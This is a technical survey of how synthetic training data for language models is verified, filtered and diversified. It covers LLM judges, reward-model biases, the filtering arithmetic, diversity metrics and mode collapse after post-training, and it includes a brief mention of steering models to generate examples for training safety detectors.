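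Synthetic data can pass rule checks and still be poor training data. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026), open models wrote sentences together with their grammatical structure, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. The models often broke the rules for trees, and structural repairs affected about 28% of the output, after which every tree was valid. But a parser trained on the trees from Gemma 12B got only 24.9% of the links and their labels right on real sentences, compared with 93.2% for a parser trained on human annotations.

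Running a generated program or database query is a stronger check, because it tests what the code does. It catches crashes and many logic errors, but only those that the test data triggers. For example, a query that wrongly doesn't exclude repealed appropriations will still return the right total if the test database contains none.

If no program can check an answer, the developer can have the teacher answer the question several times and keep the question only when most of the answers match. Random mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers, so this filter catches them well. It misses mistakes that the teacher makes every time, such as always reporting the figure that an amended bill strikes out. It also removes hard questions. Suppose at least three of five independent answers must match, and wrong answers rarely match each other. A question the teacher gets right 70% of the time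 then has an 84% chance of being kept, while one it gets right 30% of the time has a 16% chance.

### Judges outside their competence

An anchored rubric defines each point on an LLM judge's scale, which helps keep scores comparable. GoalCover, for example, defines six fixed points. But an anchored rubric can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks.

The largest recent test of judges is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models on three benchmarks with known labels. Besides raw agreement with the labels, they computed Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

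κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each verdict. Correcting for chance matters for filters. If 95% of a teacher's samples are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chat answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, although its raw agreement was 84.9%. Norman and colleagues found gaps of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa for every judge and attributed them to chance agreement. But chance can't explain gaps this large, because agreement of 84.9% gives a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts are equally common. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, and the kappa probably includes them, so much of the gap may reflect how badly judges predict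 ties.

The ranking of judges also changed with the kind of question, which is a more useful result for filtering. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect whether an answer is objectively correct. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. A developer who picks a judge because it agrees with people's preferences may therefore choose one that is poor at recognizing errors.

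Judging an answer requires much the same knowledge as answering the question. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's own performance on a task affects its validity as a judge of that task, and warns that its verdicts can look plausible when they are wrong. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models averaged below 40% for substantive accuracy on the qualifying exam for Poland's appeal chamber for public procurement. When another model graded their answers, its grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The examiners noticed that GPT-4.1's rulings looked professionally drafted at first glance, so a judge that responds to format and tone would pass them.

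### Position, length and familiar style

A judge can give the same result across repeated runs and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency, yet the order of the answers strongly affected both. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that scoring each answer in its own prompt avoids this problem. Most data filters already work that way.

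The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict for any of the 21 judges, with correlations of about 0.01 or less. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. This makes the near-zero correlations a little suspicious, since a good judge should show some preference for length when longer answers are more complete. A developer can easily test a judge by padding some good samples with filler and checking whether their scores rise.

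Judges may also favour text like their own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work showing that models recognize and prefer their own output, and later work that traces the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. A teacher that also serves as the judge may approve its own habits along with its good answers. The same review mentions that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human ratings better than one large judge.

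### Reward models

A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers and gives each answer a single score, without a written rubric. It costs less to run than a large judge model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, for biases unrelated to correctness.

For the length test, Fein and colleagues generated three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a concise correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a wordy correct one of about 477 words. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. An older reward model chose the correct answer much more often when it was wordy, while several newer ones chose it less often. Fein and colleagues connect the newer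 models' bias to training data curated to remove the old preference for length, which suggests that a correction designed for one generation of reward models can harm the next.

Five models were on average 22.6% less accurate at picking a correct answer when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Filtering with such a model would remove many honest expressions of doubt from the training data.

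Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the model's internal activations over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers, and scaled the difference between the averages to length one. With this direction p, they changed each answer's activations h to

h′ = h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). This worked for length, hedging and the order of answers. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the writing style of particular models, which don't seem to lie along a single direction.

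Reward models can also fail on unfamiliar tasks, even when they score well on benchmarks. In experiments by Kessler and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score for its size at the time did worse than random selection on Game of 24, an unusual puzzle.

### What a filter leaves behind

The effect of a filter depends on three numbers. Let b be the share of bad samples before filtering, t the probability that the verifier accepts a good sample, and f the probability that it accepts a bad one. The share of bad samples among those it accepts is

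b′ = b·f / (b·f + (1 − b)·t)

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) provides realistic values. A language model graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, and people graded the same answers. The people considered 28% of them incorrect. The judge accepted 85% of the correct answers and 3.2% of the incorrect ones, so

b′ = (0.28 × 0.032) / (0.28 × 0.032 + 0.72 × 0.85) ≈ 0.014

Filtering with this judge would reduce the share of bad answers from 28% to 1.4%. The judge would accept 62% of answers, so the developer would need about 1.6 drafts for each one kept. In most of its mistakes, the judge rejected answers that were right but not specific enough. In a filter, such mistakes cost money but add no errors to the data.

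The false acceptance rate matters more. If the judge accepted 30% of the bad answers, 12% of the filtered set would be bad. The result also depends on the quality of the teacher's drafts. If the task were harder and 60% of the drafts were bad, about 5% of those the original judge accepted would be bad. The human graders in *Beyond Case Law* had official answers to compare against. Newly invented questions have none, so a developer should measure t and f on a few hundred generated samples that experts have checked.

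These averages can hide a type of error that the judge always misses. Suppose that 5% of all drafts report a struck-out amount as current, that the judge never detects this error, and that it handles the other 23% of bad drafts as before. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts about 61 good ones, the 5 with old amounts, and fewer than 1 of the other bad ones. Filtering removes nearly all the other bad drafts but raises the share with old amounts from 5% to 7.5%.

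A second filter helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two verifiers err independently, each multiplies the ratio of bad samples to good ones by f/t. Two judges from the same model family may miss the same errors, in which case adding the second doesn't remove them. For the struck-out amounts, a short program that searches the bill for "strike" and "insert" would be a better addition than another judge.

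### Duplicates and overlap with tests

Duplicate removal usually compares wording. Lago and colleagues used MinHash, which quickly estimates the share of distinct elements two texts have in common, and kept no two samples with an estimated overlap above 0.4. They also removed near-copies of the human examples. To end up with as many samples as the human datasets, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times more.

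A filter of this kind misses samples that describe the same bill in different words. It can also delete useful contrasts. If two sentences have ten distinct words each and differ only in that one says "raises" where the other says "cuts", they share nine of eleven distinct words, an overlap of 0.82. Such pairs may be among the most valuable samples for a model that has to track changes to an appropriation.

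Developers need to check separately for overlap with the test questions, because it inflates the score they use to judge everything else. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) first removed text that shared eight consecutive words or word pieces with a test question. This catches copying but misses paraphrases, so they also measured how similar each sample's embedding was to that of the closest test question.

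Similarity to test questions doesn't prove contamination on its own, so researchers split one dataset at a similarity of 0.35 and trained a separate model on each part. Both models improved by nearly the same amount on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so the gain didn't depend on samples that resembled the test. Developers can run the same experiment when an embedding check suggests contamination, though it requires two more training runs.

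### Data that suits one student and not another

All the checks so far treat quality as a property of the data. Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether it also depends on the student. Their student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Four source models generated text with no prompt except the marker that opens a document, and the student trained on about five million tokens from each source.

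The student, a small Qwen2.5 model, improved most when trained on text it had generated itself. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series, came second. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is larger and more capable still but was trained differently, helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. The LLaMA model did no better when trained on the small Qwen model's text than on its own, and did worse on two tests, so the Qwen text was not better for every student.

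The probability a student model assigns to a text doesn't seem to explain how well it learns from that text. Alemohammad and colleagues measured the student's average loss per token. At a high randomness setting, the Qwen student's loss was 9.10 on its own text and 9.01 on the LLaMA text, yet only its own text improved its reasoning scores. They suggest that the two texts push the student's weights in different directions, but they didn't measure those directions.

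This setting is far from goal-conditioned generation, because none of the text taught a specified skill or corrected an error. Much of it was probably incoherent. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, a loss of 9 means that the student typically gave each token a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Kessler and colleagues had GPT-4o teach students from three other model families and got large gains, so a teacher that supplies correct answers to well-chosen questions can be useful across families. The ranking by kinship also rests on a few small models. The narrower practical lesson is that a dataset that worked well for one student still needs to be tested on the next.

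### Measuring fidelity and diversity

A synthetic dataset may cover too little even if every sample is correct. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that compare a generated set with a reference set. An embedding model first gives every text a position. Fidelity then measures whether each generated text lies close to some reference text, and diversity measures whether the generated texts spread over the whole reference set.

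Let the generated set G have positions θᵢ with weights αᵢ, and let the reference set H have positions ηⱼ. Let r be the average distance between two texts drawn at random from H. Then

fidelity = exp(−(1/r) · Σᵢ αᵢ · minⱼ d(θᵢ, ηⱼ))

diversity = exp(−(1/r) · [W(G, H) − Σᵢ αᵢ · minⱼ d(θᵢ, ηⱼ)])

where d is distance. The sum is the average distance from a generated text to its nearest reference text. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that the generated texts would have to move to reproduce the reference set, with the right number of texts in each place. The two scores multiply to exp(−W/r), so together they account for the whole difference between the sets.

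Suppose half the reference bills lie at 0 on a line and grant a single sum, and half lie at 10 and amend an earlier sum. Two bills drawn at random are 5 apart on average, so r = 5. If all the generated bills lie at 0, each matches a reference bill exactly and fidelity is 1. Half of them would have to move a distance of 10, so W = 5 and diversity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. If half the generated bills instead lie at 1 and half at 11, fidelity falls to 0.82 but diversity is 1.

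To check that the scores measure what they should, Wang and colleagues took texts with known topics and varied the number of topics in a set. The diversity score rose with the number of topics in all ten collections, while the fidelity score mostly stayed about the same. They then tested whether the scores predict training results. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite GSM8K problems, using between 0.1% and 10% of the originals as seeds, and had a newer model write the solutions. This produced seven datasets that were similar in size but differed widely in diversity.

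After Llama-3.2-1B was trained on each of the seven datasets, its accuracy on real GSM8K questions correlated with diversity at 0.97 and with fidelity at −0.67, though the fidelity correlation could be chance with so few datasets. The design made the high correlation with diversity likely, because the researchers varied almost nothing except the number of seeds, which would probably have predicted accuracy about as well. The reference set was also a synthetic version of the entire GSM8K training set. A developer with a capability gap has no such complete reference, and the score can't reveal a missing case if the reference lacks it too. The feature coverage that FAC Synthesis measures has the same limit.

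### Ranking datasets without labels

Chen and Zhong worked with less: a small sample of real inputs without answers. They compared several measures, which they call proxies, for choosing among synthetic datasets:

- Proxy-A-Distance (PAD) trains a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from real ones and equals 1 − 2e, where e is its error rate. If the classifier can only guess, PAD is 0 and the synthetic data looks realistic.
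- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) adds the average similarity among real inputs to the average among synthetic ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups.
- Mean distance to medoid (MDM) groups the synthetic samples and measures how far they lie from the central sample of their group. It is a measure of spread and ignores the real data.
- MAUVE, an older measure, combines penalties for unrealistic text and for missing kinds of text.
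- LENS, their own proposal, has a language model describe how the real and synthetic inputs differ. Another model uses the description to guess where each input came from, and more mistakes mean a better dataset.

The researchers trained a model on every dataset, then checked what results a developer would have got by using only the three datasets that each proxy ranked highest. The table gives average scores out of 100 on real test data. LENS here uses a 32-billion-parameter scorer and a correction for the scorer's biases, such as a bias toward the answer "likely".

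| Task | All datasets | PAD | MMD² | MDM | MAUVE | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 49.6 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Database queries | 37.8 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Image classification | 56.9 | 56.5 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Web navigation | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 |

Every proxy was useful for tweets and database queries, but the gains on images and web navigation were small or absent. MDM had the highest rank correlation with performance for tweets, 0.68, but its correlation for images was −0.30, so choosing the most spread-out image sets hurt performance. By contrast, perplexity, which measures how well a model trained on the synthetic set predicts the real inputs, had an average correlation of −0.11 for database queries and was of no use.

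MMD² looks like a better default than LENS, since it improved the average on all four tasks. Chen and Zhong recommend LENS for complex tasks such as web navigation, but the evidence for this is thin. LENS had a rank correlation of only 0.15 there, and it gained 0.5 points while the much simpler MMD² gained 0.7. Chen and Zhong also write that LENS was the only proxy with a positive correlation on every task and split, but they report a correlation of −0.28 for one group of image classes.

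For database queries, increasing the sample of real inputs from 25 to 50 raised the average rank correlation of PAD from 0.16 to 0.59 and that of MAUVE from 0.23 to 0.67. Collecting a few dozen more real inputs may therefore help more than choosing a better proxy.

None of these proxies measures the quality of the answers. If half the summaries in a dataset had the wrong amounts, its scores would stay the same as long as the bills looked real. For goal-conditioned data, the real inputs should also come from the intended use. If the developer takes them from the old training pool, which lacks amended bills, a dataset will score worse for including such bills.

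### Watching a model learn the samples

Lago and colleagues judged samples by how a small model learns them. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model that suits classification, and recorded after each of T stages the probability pₜ that it gave to the sample's label. The average is the sample's confidence:

γ = (1/T) · Σₜ pₜ(y | x)

Variability is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. Correctness is the share of stages at which the sample's label was the model's top choice. If there are two possible labels and the sample's label gets probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at three stages, its confidence is 0.6, its variability is 0.24 and its correctness is two thirds. All three measures are calculated from the sample's own label, so a wrong label usually makes a sample look hard. But if the same mistake runs through the whole dataset, the model can learn it, and the mislabeled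 samples will look easy.

The researchers then used these measures to select a third of each dataset and trained new models on only that third. The table shows accuracy on SST-5, a task that involves rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale.

| Training samples | Written by Gemma 12B | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.3 | 58.1 |
| Random third | 38.7 | 54.2 |
| Third with highest confidence | 19.9 | 56.5 |
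| Third with highest correctness | 42.4 | 59.3 |

The easy samples of human data were still good training material, but a model trained on the highest-confidence synthetic samples did no better than guessing among five classes. Those samples may have been so uniform, or so concentrated in one class, that the model learned to give the same answer to every input.

Lago and colleagues conclude that high correctness is the best criterion for choosing synthetic data. Across two classification tasks and four generating models, the third of samples with the highest correctness beat a random third in six of eight comparisons. But the ranking of the selection methods was far from reliable. For the Gemma reviews, the hardest thirds, chosen by low confidence or low correctness, reached 37.6% and 42.0%, so the hardest samples were nearly as useful as the best ones. For human data, the same choices reached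 only 33.2% and 30.2%. Some runs also failed completely. With reviews from Olmo, another open model, a random third gave 17.6% while the full set gave 43.0%, a gap too large for sample quality to easily explain.

These measures also depend on the model being trained. When Lago and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with other models, the measures changed less evenly for synthetic samples than for human ones, which suggests that some synthetic data may suit particular architectures. This fits the finding that data can suit one student model and not another, so a small model may not be a reliable stand-in for a large student.

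### When samples show the target too strongly

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) found that maximizing how clearly a dataset's samples show the target trait can be a mistake. They wanted examples of unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated or sycophantic (flattering) answers for training safety detectors, but well-trained models rarely produce such answers when asked normally.

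Activation steering changes the model's internal activations as it generates text. A simple version takes the average activations on examples with the trait, subtracts the average on examples without it, and adds a multiple λ of the difference at each step. Deshpande and colleagues tried four ways of finding the direction to add and seven values of λ for each of the four traits, for a total of 112 configurations. For each configuration, they generated a set of bad examples and trained a detector with it in place of the real bad examples. They tested the detectors on real data by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad answer above a random good one.

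Detectors tended to perform worse when trained on samples that a judge rated as showing the trait more strongly, with correlations of −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness. Stronger steering made the trait more obvious, but it also made the samples less coherent and more alike. With one method, the hallucination detector's score fell from 0.988 to 0.653 when the steering strength λ rose from 0.4 to 0.7. A detector probably learns little about subtle cases from exaggerated ones.

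The usual rule for choosing λ takes the harmonic mean of success and coherence. Deshpande and colleagues added diversity:

H = 3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

with each term scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A low value for any of them pulls the result down. If success and coherence are both 0.9, the old rule gives 0.9 regardless of diversity. With a diversity of 0.1, the new rule gives 0.25.

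Unlike the old rule, the new one correlated positively with performance for all four traits. For unfaithfulness, the correlation rose from −0.05 to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the diversity measure. With 28 configurations per trait, even 0.27 could be due to chance, and coherence alone correlated better with performance on this trait, at 0.60. Adding diversity thus made the rule more consistent but not very accurate. In a follow-up with 24 configurations that steered a single layer of the model, the correlations were between 0.62 and 0.65.

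Only 29 of the 112 steered datasets gave a better detector than data from adversarial prompts designed to draw out the bad behaviour, and none did for toxicity. A developer should therefore keep a carefully designed prompt as a baseline. The bill summarizer faces a similar danger if the developer keeps the samples that a judge rates highest for "preserving monetary amounts", because the set may fill up with bills that contain little except amounts.

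### Choosing between conflicting signals

Diversity predicted accuracy almost perfectly for the synthetic mathematics problems but was misleading for image classification, probably because of differences in the data. The mathematics datasets varied in little besides diversity, so diversity determined the result. Many of the synthetic images had ambiguous content or doubtful labels, and images like these also increase a dataset's measured diversity. A measure can predict usefulness only when the candidate datasets differ in the property it measures and are roughly equal in the others. Correctness should therefore be checked first, since measures of diversity and realism don't detect wrong answers.

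Studies also disagree about whether to select for difficulty. Kessler and colleagues got the best results by choosing seeds that made the student uncertain, while Lago and colleagues found that selecting the hardest samples generally gave weaker models. Kessler and colleagues had a capable teacher write and answer a new question for each hard seed, so the training samples were difficult but mostly correct. Lago and colleagues trained directly on the hardest samples, including any that looked hard because their labels were wrong. Difficulty therefore seems useful for deciding what kinds of samples to generate, but not for deciding whether to trust an existing sample.

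Correctness and diversity can conflict even after good filtering. From a large pool of sentences, Zhang and colleagues selected those with the highest sum of plausibility and diversity scores. Training Llama-3.1-8B on this selection instead of the whole pool raised the diversity of the model's own sentences from 31.4 to 34.2 but lowered their quality from 47.2 to 44.7. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile can't be determined by a measure, because it depends on the model's purpose. It may be worthwhile for a model that suggests story ideas, but not for one that summarizes bills, which must get the amounts right.

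Signals that take little compute are most reliable for ruling out bad datasets. When two datasets both pass, the difference between their scores is usually too small to trust, so the developer should train the actual student model on a small sample of each.

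## Why generated data is too uniform, and what widens it

Mode collapse occurs when a language model keeps returning a few likely outputs although many others would be just as good. It can make a synthetic dataset too uniform in a single round of generation, before any student trains on it. *SimpleStrat*, which proposes a way to vary a model's answers, reports that a model asked to play rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. A developer who sends a teacher the same request for a bill 1,000 times has the same problem, but differences in wording make it harder to notice.

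### How a set can grow without gaining cases

A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature reshapes those probabilities first. For a single choice, a temperature of T changes the probability p(y) of option y to

p_T(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/T)

A sampling temperature below 1 makes the most likely option even more likely. Suppose a model generates a bill that grants one sum with a probability of 0.75, and a bill that amends an earlier sum with a probability of 0.25. A temperature of 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. A temperature above 1 makes rare options more likely, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) points out that it can't change which options are more likely than others. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) also cites evidence that higher temperatures add more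 incoherence than novelty.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can have much the same effect as a low temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the people who rate answers, because people tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model considered it more likely. The researchers describe the reward that post-training maximizes as

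r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_base(y | x)

where r_true is the real usefulness of answer y, π_base is the base model and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Post-training usually also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. The best model under both pressures is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When many answers are equally useful, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so only the sharpening by γ remains. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, both clearly above zero. They come from average probabilities per token, so they are evidence that the bias exists but don't give the value of γ for whole answers.

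Suppose there are 50 equally useful kinds of bill, and the base model gives 10 common kinds a probability of 8% each and 40 rare kinds 0.5% each. A set of 100 samples then contains about 26 kinds on average, and a set of 1,000 contains nearly all 50. With γ = 3, a common kind becomes 4,096 times as likely as a rare one, instead of 16 times, so 100 samples contain 10.1 kinds on average and 1,000 contain 11.0. The developer would need about 41,000 samples to expect one example of any given rare kind.

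A filter can narrow the set again. If rare bills make up 20% of the base model's output, and a verifier accepts 30% of them but 90% of the common ones, they make up under 8% of the accepted samples. This can happen when the verifier compares samples with an incomplete reference. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations, such as hospitals, that can't pool their records. Selecting samples by comparing them with one hospital's records keeps those that resemble its own cases and removes rare cases that matter elsewhere.

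### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every training stage. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. Their main measure of diversity was the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which reflects meaning more than wording.

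Two of the model lines, Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. Think's fine-tuning data is about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers. Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

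| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss of variety to its two teachers and recommend using more teachers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two datasets also differ in content and format, and Instruct had already been through Think's fine-tuning. The two lines also end at nearly the same level of variety, so the training data seems to explain when variety is lost better than how much remains.

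Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. To separate these from useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. For example, if diversity falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, narrowing among correct answers accounts for 60% of the loss. By this calculation, the share was 83% for instructions with checkable constraints, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming tasks and less than 10% for another. RL-Zero's high diversity is also less impressive because its versions solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems on the first attempt, while Think solved 93%.

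Generated text can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. On a story-writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A duplicate filter that compares words would have scored the stories as much more diverse. A judge still preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. A developer who picks a teacher by the quality of single samples may therefore choose one whose outputs are very uniform.

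The loss of variety also matters if the student model later goes through reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) points out that this training stalls once repeated attempts are variants of the same solution.

### Favourites in the base model

The sharpening formula implies that the base model already favours some outputs over others. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested for such preferences by having models complete metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They first fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. This data taught the model the format "[topic] is a [vehicle]" but contained none of the images under study. The model still favoured one image for most of the topics, such as a river for time.

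They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and repeated the experiment with different images. An added image that was already the model's most common appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors, while one that had been the sixth most common appeared in 1% to 12%. The model didn't start using unlikely images from food at all. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, it still called time a river in 48 of 100 attempts.

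Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify similarity but not introduce it. This is a little too strong, because in their own results the food image for time did take hold when the training data contained five to seven copies. A developer filling a gap may therefore be able to teach a model an unusual case with several samples, though a single sample may have no effect.

Base models showed the same behaviour without fine-tuning. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", the model chose a river 87% of the time. Using a base model as the teacher may therefore help little if the prompt makes it write like an assistant.

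These experiments cover only five topics and one kind of text. Sharpening also can't be the whole explanation. It would never change which image is the favourite, but for some topics the favourite changed between the base model and the aligned ones. Still, the results fit reasonably well with the Olmo 3 study: the base model has preferences, and post-training makes them dominate.

### Fine-tuning can also restore variety

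If fine-tuning always narrowed a model, training on more data would make things worse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that it can move a model towards the right amount of variety from either side. They measure uniformity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

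C(p) = Σ p(y)²

The ratio R = C(model)/C(target) is 1 when the model is as varied as the target, above 1 when it is too uniform and below 1 when it is too varied. If people choose equally among four answers, C is 0.25. A model that gives the four answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a C of 0.52, so R is about 2.1. The inverse of C is the effective number of answers, which is 4 for the people and about 1.9 for the model.

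The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two models started out more uniform than human solutions and two more varied, and all four moved closer to the human level.

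Small datasets could make matters worse. The model that started closest to the right level became much too uniform in early training, reaching a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. A mathematical analysis explains why the error can go either way. If b(y) is the average error in the probability of answer y over many training runs, the expected excess in collisions is

Σ Var q(y) + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y)b(y)

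where q is the fine-tuned model and p the target. The first two sums can't be negative, so they push towards uniformity. The third is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers, and it can outweigh the other two.

The researchers also prove that the difference between C(p) and C(q) is at most √KL(p‖q), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the model is from the target. A model that has learned the target well must therefore have about the right amount of variety. But we can't tell from the ratio alone whether a model has the right answers, because a model that favours the wrong one of the four can have the same C as a model that favours the right one.

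The target here is whatever produced the training data, which in these experiments was people. If a collapsed teacher writes the data, then by the same theorem a student that learns it well will become as uniform as that data. The work of Skobelev and colleagues is therefore a reason to collect real answers where possible, and to make the teacher's output more varied where it isn't.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

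Verbalized sampling changes only the request. The developer asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The argument is that a model tends to give the most typical response, which is the most typical item when the request is for one item but a varied list when the request is for a distribution. The developer can also ask for answers with probabilities below a limit such as 0.10, and lower limits gave more varied results.

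In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one item at a time. They also measured the diversity of poems from successive checkpoints of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, whereas verbalized sampling kept it near 30%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was suppressing the model's reasoning. The Tulu results suggest that changing the request can recover much of the lost diversity, but not all of it.

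Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The probabilities mattered more for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

The researchers also used the method to generate training data. For each kind of request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions. Qwen3-32B answered them, and three smaller models trained on these questions and answers. The table shows their average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

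| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8 |
| One question per request | 30.6 |
| Five questions per request | 34.3 |
| Five questions with probabilities | 36.1 |
| Five with probabilities, then five more in the same conversation, and so on | 37.5 |

Questions requested one at a time made the students worse on average. Asking for five at once accounts for 3.7 of the 5.5 points between single requests and the basic form of verbalized sampling. This is good evidence that the form of the request affects the value of the data, but it doesn't prove that variety was the cause, since requests for unlikely questions may also produce harder ones.

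These methods work within short lists. A model can list five varied bills in one call and five much like them in the next, and *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* warns that methods that widen a small set of answers soon repeat themselves. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation helps, but the conversation eventually fills the context window.

### Choosing the case before the text

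A developer can also choose what each sample is about before the teacher writes it. In NeMo Data Designer, Greco and colleagues use a program to draw attributes such as topic, difficulty and output format at random, then put them in the prompt. A draw can depend on earlier ones, so the program can ensure, for example, that an amended amount is larger than the original. The developer can then set how often each case occurs instead of leaving it to the teacher. In the example with 50 kinds of bill, 1,000 samples divided equally would include 20 of each.

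This adds variety in every listed attribute, provided the teacher follows the prompt. Greco and colleagues report that training on 9,949 samples made this way, with varied topics and levels of complexity, raised a model's accuracy on JSONSchemaBench, a test of structured output, from 80.2% to 86.9%. The pipeline also generated several answers to each request and checked them with a program, so the result doesn't show how much the random draws contributed. *SimpleStrat* reports that dividing the possible answers into groups and sampling from each gives up to five times as much coverage on questions with many valid answers.

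*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that handwritten lists of personas and scenarios limit variety to what their designer anticipated, and that there are soon too many combinations to write out. It proposes using generative flow networks instead, which learn to build combinations and to give unlikely ones a reasonable chance of being generated.

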